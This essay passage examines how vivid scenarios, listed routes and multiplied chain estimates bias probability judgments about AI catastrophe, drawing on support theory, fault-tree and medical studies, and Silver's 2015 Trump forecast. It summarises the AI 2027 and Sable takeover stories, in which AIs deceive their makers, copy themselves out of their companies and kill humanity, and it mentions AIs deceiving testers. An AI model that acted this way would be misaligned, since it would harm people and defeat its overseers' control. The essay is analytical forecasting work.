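Reading a finished scenario takes less effort than composing an explanation, so the effect on readers could be weaker. According to Smith and Shaffer's *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, earlier studies conflict, and vivid material can help or hinder persuasion depending on whether it fits the theme of the message. The most vivid events in a takeover story are usually its theme, so vividness should make the story more persuasive.

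Businesses have used stories about the future for decades in scenario planning, where managers develop several detailed futures before favouring any of them. Litchfield and Fan found that rigorous studies of the method were scarce. Its practitioners also use it to make managers consider possibilities they would otherwise ignore, rather than to estimate probabilities. A company can benefit from planning for an oil crisis even if its managers end up overestimating the chance of one. Philip Tetlock's scenario exercises with experts, covered in the next section, come closer to testing how scenarios affect probability estimates.

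### The AI takeover stories in circulation

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. A fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027 and finds signs that its latest system is working against it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and in 2030 its AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can monitor. Humans survive, though a small group holds enormous power.

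Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented the scenario as their best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They wrote the racing ending by asking what seemed most plausible at each step. For the other ending, they started from the same branching point and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. They argued that filling in a whole picture made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions let others check later who was right.

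Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave no probability for the story in *AI 2027* as a whole. He had told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, but that figure covers every route to such an outcome. The year in the title was the authors' most likely date, and their median dates were later. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would arrive between 2027 and 2195. His co-author Eli Lifland's 80% range was 2028 to 2165. A reader who follows the plot month by month through 2027 gets no sense of how wide those ranges are.

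The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, tells a story about an AI called Sable. Sable copies itself out of the company that made it, releases an engineered virus that causes cancers, becomes indispensable to the people searching for cures, and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the real course of events would be different. They compare it to a game against a much stronger chess program, where it is easy to predict who will win even though nobody can predict the program's moves.

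They attach no probability to Sable's story either. The book's main claim, which they treat as close to certain, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. By their own account, the story is not the evidence for that claim. A reader who becomes more worried because Sable's plan seems workable has been persuaded by the part that the authors regard as unpredictable. Finding a flaw in the plan, meanwhile, does not answer the argument about why AI would want to carry one out.

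### Telling learning from distortion

A story can change an estimate for good reasons. Someone might think that a computer program could never do physical harm without robots, and then read about an AI that pays people to carry out laboratory work. If the reader had overlooked that possibility, the estimate should go up. Writing out a takeover also requires explaining how the AI gets from one position to the next. If a reader notices that one of those steps depends on luck or on nobody checking the bank statements, the estimate should fall. A bare statement that AI will disempower humanity has no such steps for readers to object to.

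The size of a justified increase depends on how likely the new route is. Let R be the event that AI causes a catastrophe by the route in the story. The total probability of a catastrophe is then

P(catastrophe) = P(R) + [1 − P(R)] × P(catastrophe if R does not happen)

Suppose a reader who has never considered route R puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and after reading the story still gives the other routes 5%. If the story persuades them that R has a 2% chance, their new estimate should be 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9%. A jump to 15% would be justified only if they gave R about 10.5%, and few people would give a single detailed route that much when asked directly. They might reply that the story taught them something more general that makes many other routes likelier too, such as that AI systems could easily hire human helpers. That is a legitimate answer, but they can check that general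 claim without the story.

An experiment could separate the two effects more directly. Researchers would randomly assign readers to four groups, all of which estimate the chance of AI catastrophe by any route:

- One group reads nothing.
- One reads a takeover story.
- One reads the takeover story and an equally detailed story in which equally capable AI arrives and no catastrophe follows.
- One reads the factual claims from the takeover story as a plain list.

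Suppose the averages are 5%, 12%, 6% and 6%, in that order. The plain list would have produced little of the increase despite conveying most of the information, and a rival story would have removed nearly all of the increase, which would point to distortion. If the averages were 5%, 12%, 11% and 11%, the plain list would have produced most of the increase and the rival story would have removed little of it, so learning would be the better explanation. Researchers have measured how AI risk arguments and events change people's estimates, as a later section describes, but comparing estimates before and after can't distinguish these two patterns.

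The third group needs a story that readers take seriously. To someone convinced that AI will kill everyone, a story of successful control may seem as far-fetched as a Marlins victory did to baseball fans. Survival is also less dramatic than extinction, and Szpunar and Schacter found that repetition made only emotional events seem more plausible, so a survival story may have less effect than an extinction story of the same length. The two endings of *AI 2027* are a partial model because they are similarly detailed. But both assume that AI research is automated during 2027, so reading the second ending can offset the first's effect on whether readers expect humans to keep control, but can't correct a distorted view of how soon that question will arise.

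A rival story can also contain information. If readers learn from it about a way to catch a deceptive AI, their estimates should fall, and the fall would not prove that the takeover story had misled them. The plain list helps with this problem, and researchers could prepare a second one for the rival story.

A different check would be to give some people a second takeover story. In another experiment, Hirt and Markman gave 548 students information about two school football teams. Explaining a convincing win by one team made students favour that team. Students who explained both a close win and a convincing win by the same team made predictions no different from those of students who had explained nothing, even though they still remembered more facts in that team's favour. If AI scenarios work the same way, people who read two stories of takeover by different routes might give a lower estimate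 than people who read one. The second story could hardly justify a lower estimate, because another way for a catastrophe to happen can't by itself make one less likely.

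## How listing the ways an event could happen raises its judged probability

Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for listing the ways an event could happen, here with a few words for each instead of a whole plot. For example, "AI causes a catastrophe" becomes "AI causes a catastrophe through an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack, a military takeover or in some other way". The last item, "some other way", is called the residual category, and it makes the list complete. The two descriptions cover the same futures, so they must have the same probability, but people often give the list a higher one.

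### Support theory

The main explanation comes from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. They assumed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which stands for the strength of the evidence that a person can think of in its favour. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

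P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

A second assumption covers lists. If A₁ and A₂ are separate ways for A to happen, and there are no others, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A general description of an event never has more support than a full list of the ways it could happen, and it may have less. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and draw attention to ones they already knew about.

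Suppose a commuter is judging whether tomorrow's train will be late or on time. If "late" has a support of 2 and "on time" has 8, the judged probability of a late train is 2/10, or 20%. A friend then asks about a train delayed "by bad weather, by a signal fault or for some other reason". If those three causes have supports of 1.5, 1 and 1.5, their total is 4, and the judged probability rises to 4/12, or 33%, even though nothing about the railway has changed.

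In 1997 Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed the equals sign:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

On this version, people can give a list less support when they judge it all at once than when they judge its items one by one and the support is added up. The commuter might give the whole list a support of 3, which makes the judged probability 3/11, or 27%. In a survey, asking one question that lists several AI dangers should therefore inflate the answer less than asking about each danger separately and adding up the results.

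Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, describe two of Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 experiments. People judged "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" more probable than a trial not ending in a guilty verdict, perhaps because some had forgotten about hung juries. They also judged death from "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" more probable than death from homicide. People already know that killers are either acquaintances or strangers, but the longer phrase may have brought to mind particular kinds of killing, such as crimes of passion. Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted the effect in three problems and found it in two.

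The best-known results concern causes of death in the United States. Tversky and Koehler's participants gave an 18% probability to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. A separate group gave natural causes as a whole 58%. This pattern, in which the parts add up to more than the whole, is called subadditivity. Random error in people's answers may also produce it, as a later section explains.

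People might take a question about a specific possibility as a hint that it is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had participants take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The participants could see that the number was arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Tversky and Koehler also found more subadditivity when the evidence was compatible with the possibilities people were judging. Much of the evidence about AI is compatible with several kinds of catastrophe. For example, a report that an AI system deceived its testers fits a takeover by cyberattack, pathogen or political manipulation, so it could raise the estimate for each. Adding up those estimates would then count the same report three times.

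### Doctors and unspecified possibilities

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect among doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest were given the same list plus appendicitis and two other diagnoses. All of them knew that the patient had only one condition and that their estimates should add up to 100%.

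Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The long list named some of the diagnoses that this option covered, and doctors who saw it gave the same set of possibilities a total of 69%. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% among doctors with the short list. Appendicitis is a textbook cause of this kind of abdominal pain, so most of the doctors must have known about it. They seem to have given it too little weight when it was covered only by "none of the above".

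In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, knowing that colleagues were judging the others.

| Outcome for the patient | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
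| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Each physician apparently gave extra weight to the one period that the question named. Forgetfulness can't explain this total, because every physician knows that a patient might live for five years instead of fifteen.

Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of a group of 149 medical students to estimate the chance that the heart patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half to estimate the chance that he would die during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people simply exaggerated whatever they were judging, the total should have exceeded 100%. Support theory predicts a total of 100% here, because the two shares in its formula always add up to 1 when the same two descriptions are compared. Totals above 100% appear when a specific possibility is compared with several unnamed ones.

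Lists can also change decisions. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache and decided whether to order a brain scan. When the case notes mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% wanted the scan. When the notes also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did, although both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible.

### The car that would not start

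People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees, which start from a failure and branch into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Six branches each named a kind of cause, such as the battery or the fuel system, and a seventh was labelled "all other problems". People estimated how often each branch would account for the failure.

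People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8%. Other people saw a tree without three of the named branches, which the first group had given about 39% in total. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%. It rose to only 14%, and people assigned most of the difference to the branches still listed. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

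People judged a branch of the tree to be more important when it was split into two. But adding detail to the tree made little difference, so giving a cause its own heading seems to raise its judged importance more than describing it at greater length under a shared one.

A list of AI dangers works like a fault tree, with civilization as the system that could fail. Suppose the list names pathogens, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but leaves the gradual loss of human influence under "other". Respondents will probably give "other" too little probability, even if they would have given gradual loss of influence a large share had the list named it. A low estimate for "other" is therefore weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

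### Equal shares for each category

The number of categories can affect judged probability even when nobody could have forgotten any of them. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, describe an example from Fox and Rottenstreich (2003). People gave a higher probability to "the hottest day next week will be Sunday" when it was worded as "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week". The statements mean the same thing, but the first wording suggests seven possibilities and the second suggests two (Sunday is the hottest day or it isn't).

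Fox and Rottenstreich argued that people start by giving each category an equal share, here 1/2 or 1/7, and then adjust too little for what they know. This makes judged probabilities depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found it again in 2005 with the kind of category lists that decision analysts use to get probabilities from experts. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias towards equal shares, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. The bias may also explain part of the fault tree result, since an equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four.

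A simple formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Let w be the weight that someone gives to equal shares, and suppose that catastrophe takes up k of the n categories in a question:

judged probability = w × k/n + (1 − w) × considered view

Suppose a respondent's considered view is that AI catastrophe has a 5% chance, and w is 0.2.

| Categories in the question | Equal share for catastrophe | Judged probability |
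|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% | 14% |
| One kind of catastrophe; four kinds of survival | 20% | 8% |
| Three kinds of catastrophe; two kinds of survival | 60% | 16% |

The weight of 0.2 is invented, and someone who knows the subject well might have a much smaller one. But even a plain yes-or-no question raises this respondent's estimate well above 5%, so a holistic estimate isn't a neutral standard for judging the others. The future of AI also doesn't divide naturally into a fixed number of categories, the way a week divides into days. A later section discusses a question in which an expert panel had to divide their probability among three scenarios.

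### When a list lowers the estimate

Listing the ways an event could happen doesn't always raise its judged probability. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples made no difference and that listing atypical ones lowered the estimate. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". This contradicts support theory, which says that a general description should never have more support than the list.

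The 2001 experiment by Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggests why. The researchers asked 162 students in Britain and the United States to judge how likely events were, such as that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. Some students saw a typical example in the question ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and others saw an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Two more groups memorized a word list containing one of the examples and then answered the question with no example in it. The averages below cover the seven events the researchers analysed.

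| Form of the question | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| General description only | 56.2% |
| Typical example in the question | 57.3% |
| Atypical example in the question | 44.6% |
| General description, after memorizing a typical example | 55.1% |
| General description, after memorizing an atypical example | 55.0% |

Having horses in mind made no difference to people's estimates unless the question mentioned horses. Sloman and colleagues proposed that people interpret a general description through its typical examples, so naming those examples adds nothing. Naming an atypical example may displace the typical ones people would otherwise have considered. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai explain in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that the estimate then falls if the atypical example is less convincing than those it displaces, and rises if it is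 more convincing. Sloman and colleagues found both effects.

The theory might still hold if people sometimes average support instead of adding it. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add when they think about frequencies or reasons, and average when they judge by resemblance. Some evidence comes from judgments about Linda, the outspoken woman from the conjunction experiments. People rated "Linda is a journalist" as more probable than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", even though the second statement is true whenever the first is.

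A list can also lower an estimate by being tiresome to read. Redden and Frederick's *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011) reports six studies in which unpacking often made events seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. The extra detail made the event less simple, which people took as a sign that it was improbable.

### What this predicts for exotic AI takeover routes

Suppose a newcomer to the subject gives "AI takes control from humanity" a support of 1 and the alternative a support of 19, for a judged probability of 5%. Most of the support for a takeover comes from familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. The newcomer is then asked whether AI will take control "by building self-replicating nanomachines, by founding a religion or in any other way". The newcomer now thinks mainly about nanomachines and religions, finds them far-fetched, and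 gives the list a support of 0.4. The judged probability falls to 0.4/19.4, or about 2%.

A list of exotic routes can lower the answer to a single question, but asking about each route separately could raise the total. The same person might give nanomachines 1%, an AI religion 0.5% and all other routes 5%, for a total of 6.5%. Averaging can't lower this total, because no route can have a probability below zero.

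Whether a route is exotic depends on the reader. Someone who has followed the AI debate for years may regard nanomachines as a standard example, so mentioning them should have little effect on that person's estimate. An unfamiliar route that the reader finds convincing, such as an AI hiring human helpers, should raise the estimate.

Across four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai found that listing varied examples led to higher probability estimates overall than listing similar ones. For instance, they compared estimates of a businessman's chance of travelling to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city" and to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". By analogy, listing a pathogen, a cyberattack and a stock-market manipulation as possible routes to AI catastrophe should make it seem more likely than listing three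 different pathogens would.

Telling people the low probability of each route to an outcome may lower their estimate of the outcome itself. Psychologists call this the unlikelihood effect. One explanation is that small numbers make people think about how unlikely things are. Ingendahl and co-authors proposed in 2024 that some people instead break the rules of probability when they combine the numbers. On either explanation, a report that gives ten separate routes to catastrophe a 1% chance each might reassure readers more than one that gives a single figure of 10%.

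These predictions come from questions about pets, diseases and travel, but they suggest that people who want to raise concern about AI can weaken their case by leading with the strangest scenarios. They also suggest that a sceptic who describes the whole danger through those scenarios will make it seem smaller than it is.

### Tetlock's exercises with experts

Philip Tetlock combined lists with stories in exercises that he reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The book mainly covers a project in which he collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for almost 20 years. According to Collins, the experts barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many sources and distrust grand theories, were more accurate than those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

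In the scenario exercises, experts judged the probabilities of several possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and for Japan. They also worked through detailed scenarios of how these futures could come about. Only one future could happen for each country, so the probabilities for each should have added up to 1. After the scenarios, they added up to well over 1, and the foxes' totals rose the most.

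Tetlock thought that the open-mindedness that had made foxes better forecasters in the main project worked against them here. They could see how each scenario might happen and raised its probability without lowering the others enough, whereas hedgehogs dismissed scenarios that conflicted with their theories. A workshop that takes thoughtful AI forecasters through one takeover scenario after another could inflate their estimates in the same way, particularly if nobody checks what the probabilities add up to.

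Tetlock's exercises don't allow us to separate the effect of the list from the effect of the stories, because the experts had both. Like the baseball fans who explained a serious rival's win, the experts considered rival outcomes, but their totals still went up. Imagining alternatives therefore doesn't guarantee consistent probabilities.

### Which number is wrong

Like the conjunction fallacy, subadditivity shows that a set of judgments is inconsistent, but not which of them to change. In the example of American deaths, natural causes actually account for more than nine deaths in ten. People estimated 58% for natural causes as a whole and a total of 73% for the separate causes, so listing the causes brought the estimate closer to the true figure.

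The heart patient is an example of the opposite, in which the specific judgments were too high. All four of the physicians' averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so adding the probabilities of the three outcomes in which he leaves hospital would have put his chance of survival above 100%.

An overall estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe could be too low, and a total built from a list of routes could be too high. Suppose a forecaster first estimates 8% overall, and later gives 3% to an engineered pathogen, 2% to a cyberattack, 3% to a military takeover, 4% to a gradual loss of control and 3% to anything else, for a total of 15%. The 8% may be too low because the forecaster forgot about gradual loss of control, or the 15% may be too high because the forecaster gave each route extra weight while thinking about it. The right number could also lie between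 the two estimates or outside them.

The routes' probabilities can be added only if the routes exclude one another. Otherwise a catastrophe that involved both a cyberattack and a pathogen would be counted twice, like the rainy mornings with late trains. The 15% and the 8% could be consistent if the routes overlapped enough. Researchers can avoid double counting by asking which route would do the most damage, so that each catastrophe belongs to only one route.

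Scaling the five numbers down to add up to 8% would make them consistent, but it assumes that the original estimate was right and that the forecaster overestimated every route by the same proportion. Asking whether any route on the list was new to the forecaster is more informative. A new route would be a reason to raise the 8%, but if the forecaster had already considered all of them, most of the increase probably came from the extra attention.

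### Listing the ways to survive

Survival can also happen in many ways, and listing them should lower the judged probability of catastrophe. Support theory divides the support for catastrophe by the combined support for catastrophe and survival, so increasing the support for survival lowers the result. Similarly, naming three more diagnoses roughly halved the probability that the Stanford doctors gave to gastroenteritis.

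A list of ways humanity could survive might include AI progress stalling, safety methods working, governments restricting the most dangerous systems, an early accident leading to strict controls, or some other cause. Suppose someone starts with a support of 1 for catastrophe and 9 for survival, and that unpacking either one triples its support.

| What the question lists | Support for catastrophe | Support for survival | Judged probability of catastrophe |
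|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ways to catastrophe | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Ways to survive | 1 | 27 | 3.6% |
| Both | 3 | 27 | 10% |

The same person, with the same knowledge of AI, gives answers from 3.6% to 25% depending on which list they see. Listing the ways both outcomes could happen brings the estimate back to 10% only because support for each grows by the same factor. For someone who has read a lot about takeover and little about how it might fail to happen, the survival list could add more support than the takeover list. And if the ways to survive are far-fetched, the results on atypical examples suggest that listing them could make survival seem less likely.

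Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities that are described in similar detail, and to spell out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis to guard against overconfidence. By the same reasoning, any estimate of AI risk is suspect if it follows a long list on one side only, whether the list gives ten ways for AI to kill everyone or ten reasons why it never will.

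## How multiplying many steps lowers an estimate

People who think vivid stories and long lists inflate estimates may prefer a chain estimate, which gives each step a probability and multiplies them. Critics think this makes estimates too low, and that multiplying enough steps can make almost any event look impossible. The chain rule is exact, so if a chain estimate is too low, either some of its probabilities are too low or the outcome can happen without all of the steps.

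### How small shortfalls compound

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 90% for every step, and a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%.

| Number of steps | Result at 90% each | Result at 80% each | Second result as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 51% | 70% |
| 6 | 53% | 26% | 49% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 31% |

Each of the forecaster's answers looks reasonable, but multiplied over ten steps they produce less than a third of the right number. The size of the error depends on the ratio between the stated probability and the correct one. Saying 80% instead of 90% at one step lowers the final estimate by a ninth, while saying 10% instead of 20% halves it.

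Errors in opposite directions can cancel. A forecaster who says 80% for three steps that should be 90%, and 90% for three that should be 80%, still gets the right answer when multiplying all six. The product is therefore too low only if people underrate the steps more than they overrate them.

Dividing a step into smaller ones can bias an estimate downward. If a step with an 80% chance consists of two equally likely smaller steps, each should get about 89%. Someone who uses 80% to mean "probably" may give 80% to both, which lowers the estimate for the pair to 64%. A person who refuses to go above 90% for any step can't give a ten-step event more than 35%, however strong the evidence.

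### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015, Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six halves gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%.

Yudkowsky criticized this estimate in March 2016, after Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky called the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. He had earlier called it the "conjunction fallacy fallacy" because people commit it while trying to avoid the conjunction fallacy.

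In his 2007 essay on burdensome details, he had told readers to multiply the probabilities of a story's claims, but the two warnings are compatible. A story's details are usually optional, since the broad outcome could happen without them. A chain estimate treats every step as required, so adding a step that isn't required wrongly lowers the estimate.

Correcting only the last two stages wouldn't have changed Silver's forecast much. Giving each of the first four stages 50% and the last two together 74% produces 4.6%. Traders in March also had months of polls and votes to go on, so someone in August could reasonably have given the last two stages less than 74%, even assuming that Trump would pass the first four.

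Silver later accepted that his early numbers were too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as writing that 2% or 5% had been a mistake, but 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". If the last two stages had a combined probability of 74%, he would have needed about 61–67% for each of the first four, instead of 50%, to reach 10–15%. Raising the probabilities this much across the stages would have made the final estimate six to ten times higher.

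However, the multiplication may not have been the main problem. Silver mostly blamed the lack of a statistical model, according to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016). His estimates rose from 2% in August to 5% in September, about 7% in early December and 12–13% in early January. In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang (2016) suspected that FiveThirtyEight's writers disliked Trump and so resisted the evidence in his favour. If that is right, a single overall estimate would probably have been too low as well.

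Trump's nomination is also only one event. It supports a forecast of 12% over one of 2% by a factor of six, but it can't show that chain estimates are usually too low.

### Three ways a chain can go wrong

Yudkowsky thinks the most important mistake is failing to assume that the earlier steps have happened when estimating later ones. He thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he had seemed in the summer of 2015. A Trump who had already won several primaries would have been a stronger candidate, and Silver would also have needed to change his beliefs about Republican voters.

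Knowing the rule may not be enough to prevent this. According to Yudkowsky, people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Someone who doubts that AI systems will ever deceive their makers may suppose that they do, but then judge the next step without revising the beliefs that made deception seem unlikely.

His next complaint is that multiplying the steps can leave out alternative routes to the same outcome. Suppose a chain has three steps with a 50% chance each, which multiply to 12.5%. The second step is that an AI copies itself out of the company that built it. If it doesn't, there is still a 40% chance that the company gives it control of important systems, which would serve the same purpose. The chance of getting past that point is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%, and the final result is 17.5%. Yudkowsky didn't think this mistake had mattered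 much in Silver's case.

Yudkowsky also thinks people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The markets' 74% implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and then an 80% chance that he would win at the convention. Yudkowsky argues that both numbers would have sounded overconfident without the markets to support them. People who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially reluctant to give such answers. A sceptic who wants a low result also has a reason to add stages.

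An older experiment offers some support for this reluctance. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, gave one group 24 quantities, such as the air distance between New Delhi and Peking. For each, people named a value they thought had a 90% chance of being above the true one, or a 90% chance of being below it. A second group saw the median answers and gave the odds that the true value was on the side the first group expected. If the two groups had judged alike, the second group's odds would have been 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1, or 75%.

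Compared with the true values, the second group was too cautious and the first was overconfident, so the right figure lay somewhere between 75% and 90%. Over six steps, 75% each gives 18% and 90% each gives 53%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people who have to state odds start from even odds and don't move far enough away. Random error, covered in the next section, can produce a similar pull towards the middle.

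Forecasters who are reluctant to use extreme numbers give likely steps too low a probability and unlikely steps too high a one, so their reluctance lowers the combined estimate only when most of the steps are likely. If the evidence supports 5% for each of three steps and a forecaster says 15% for each, the combined estimate is 27 times too high.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman listed roughly 30 things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each.

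Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier problems not happening, although his write-up hadn't made this clear. He had left out alternative routes on purpose, because one route seemed far more likely than any that others had suggested. He also rejected the hint that he wanted a low answer. Two friends had nearly persuaded him that cryonics would work, and he became much more sceptical only after trying to put numbers on the steps. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

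One commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that happened anyway, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Revival technology would also be more likely in such a world. The commenter doubted that anyone could trace effects like this through 30 separate probabilities.

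Another commenter found Kaufman's analysis plausible but thought he had given too much probability to "something else goes wrong". A small allowance for unnamed problems has little effect in one step, but it adds up over many. If each of ten stages includes a 5% chance of an unnamed problem, those problems alone reduce the final estimate by about 40%. In the fault-tree experiment about the car that wouldn't start, people made the opposite mistake and gave unnamed causes too little probability. Kaufman later built a new model without the steps he thought very likely to succeed. He also cut most of the probability he had given to unnamed problems, because the discussion had made him more confident that his list was complete.

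### Steps that depend on the same assumption

Earlier steps change the probability of later ones mainly because the same facts affect both. For example, how hard advanced AI is to control affects whether it escapes its developers, whether it then resists being shut down, and whether governments can stop it afterwards. Someone who is unsure how hard control will be should therefore treat these steps as correlated.

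Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step's chance averages 50% across the two cases, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%, the same figure Silver got.

The correct calculation follows each possibility to the end before averaging:

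0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.27

The answer is 27%, about 17 times as high. Nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that AI is hard to control. The chain rule gives the same answer if you estimate each step's probability given what the earlier steps would reveal.

| Step | Average over the two possibilities | Probability given all the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
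| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | 50% | 90% |
| All six | 1.6% | 27% |

The first step is the most informative. If it happens, the chance that AI is hard to control rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of the second step rises to 82%. By the fourth step, the forecaster should be nearly certain that control is hard. Few people who start with 50% for every step would be comfortable raising the last three to 90%.

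A general formula covers any two steps. Let X be the chance of the first step and Y the chance of the second given the first, where both depend on facts the forecaster doesn't know. Write E for the mean over everything those facts might be, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each possibility is. Then

P(both steps happen) = E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much X and Y tend to be high or low together. It is the mean of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]). In the example, X and Y are both 0.4 above their means if control is hard and both 0.4 below if it is easy, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The product of the means is 0.25, and adding 0.16 gives 0.41, or 41%.

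Adding the covariance corrects an estimate made by multiplying 50% by 50%. A forecaster who has already raised the second step to 82% should not add it, because 0.5 × 0.82 already gives 41% and the correction would count the dependence twice.

Covariance can also be negative. A serious accident involving AI might be more likely in a world that has taken few precautions, but the accident could lead governments to impose strict controls, making the next step less likely. If two steps have chances of 90% and 10% in one set of circumstances, and 10% and 90% in another that is equally likely, each step averages 50% but both happen only 9% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, which is far too high. Forecasters should therefore ask what they would learn from the earlier steps and how people would respond, without assuming that the answer always raises the later probabilities.

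The same arithmetic affects surveys. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. Multiplying each expert's numbers and then averaging the results gives 41%, but averaging the experts' numbers for each step and then multiplying gives 25%. The second method discards the fact that the expert who expects one step also expects the other.

### Objections to calling it a fallacy

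Some critics joke about a "multiple-stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. They accept that forecasters can treat optional steps as required or condition badly on earlier ones, but they object to dismissing an estimate just because it has many stages. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post made the same complaint about his treatment of Kaufman, saying he had asserted errors without showing which of Kaufman's probabilities were wrong. Someone who thinks a chain estimate is too low should be able to name the step whose probability should be higher, or a route to the outcome that the chain leaves out.

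That demand is reasonable when the error lies in one or two steps, but it is harder to meet when the estimate for every step is slightly too low. In the first table, no single 80% would have been worth arguing about, and correcting one step to 90% would have raised the ten-step result only from 11% to 12%.

The evidence that chain estimates usually come out low is weak. Yudkowsky offers two cases, an election forecast that may have been low for other reasons and an estimate about cryonics, whose outcome nobody knows. One commenter wrote that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had multiplied steps "all the time", apparently without harm. That is only a recollection, and skilled forecasters answering questions about the next few months may find it much easier to condition on earlier steps than someone imagining the world after AI has escaped human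 control.

A better test would randomly assign forecasters to different versions of the same question. One group would estimate probabilities for three steps, and another would do so for the same three steps divided into nine. If both groups had the same information but multiplying the second group's probabilities consistently gave a lower result, the number of steps would be affecting the estimate. If the questions resolved within a year, researchers could also check which version was more accurate.

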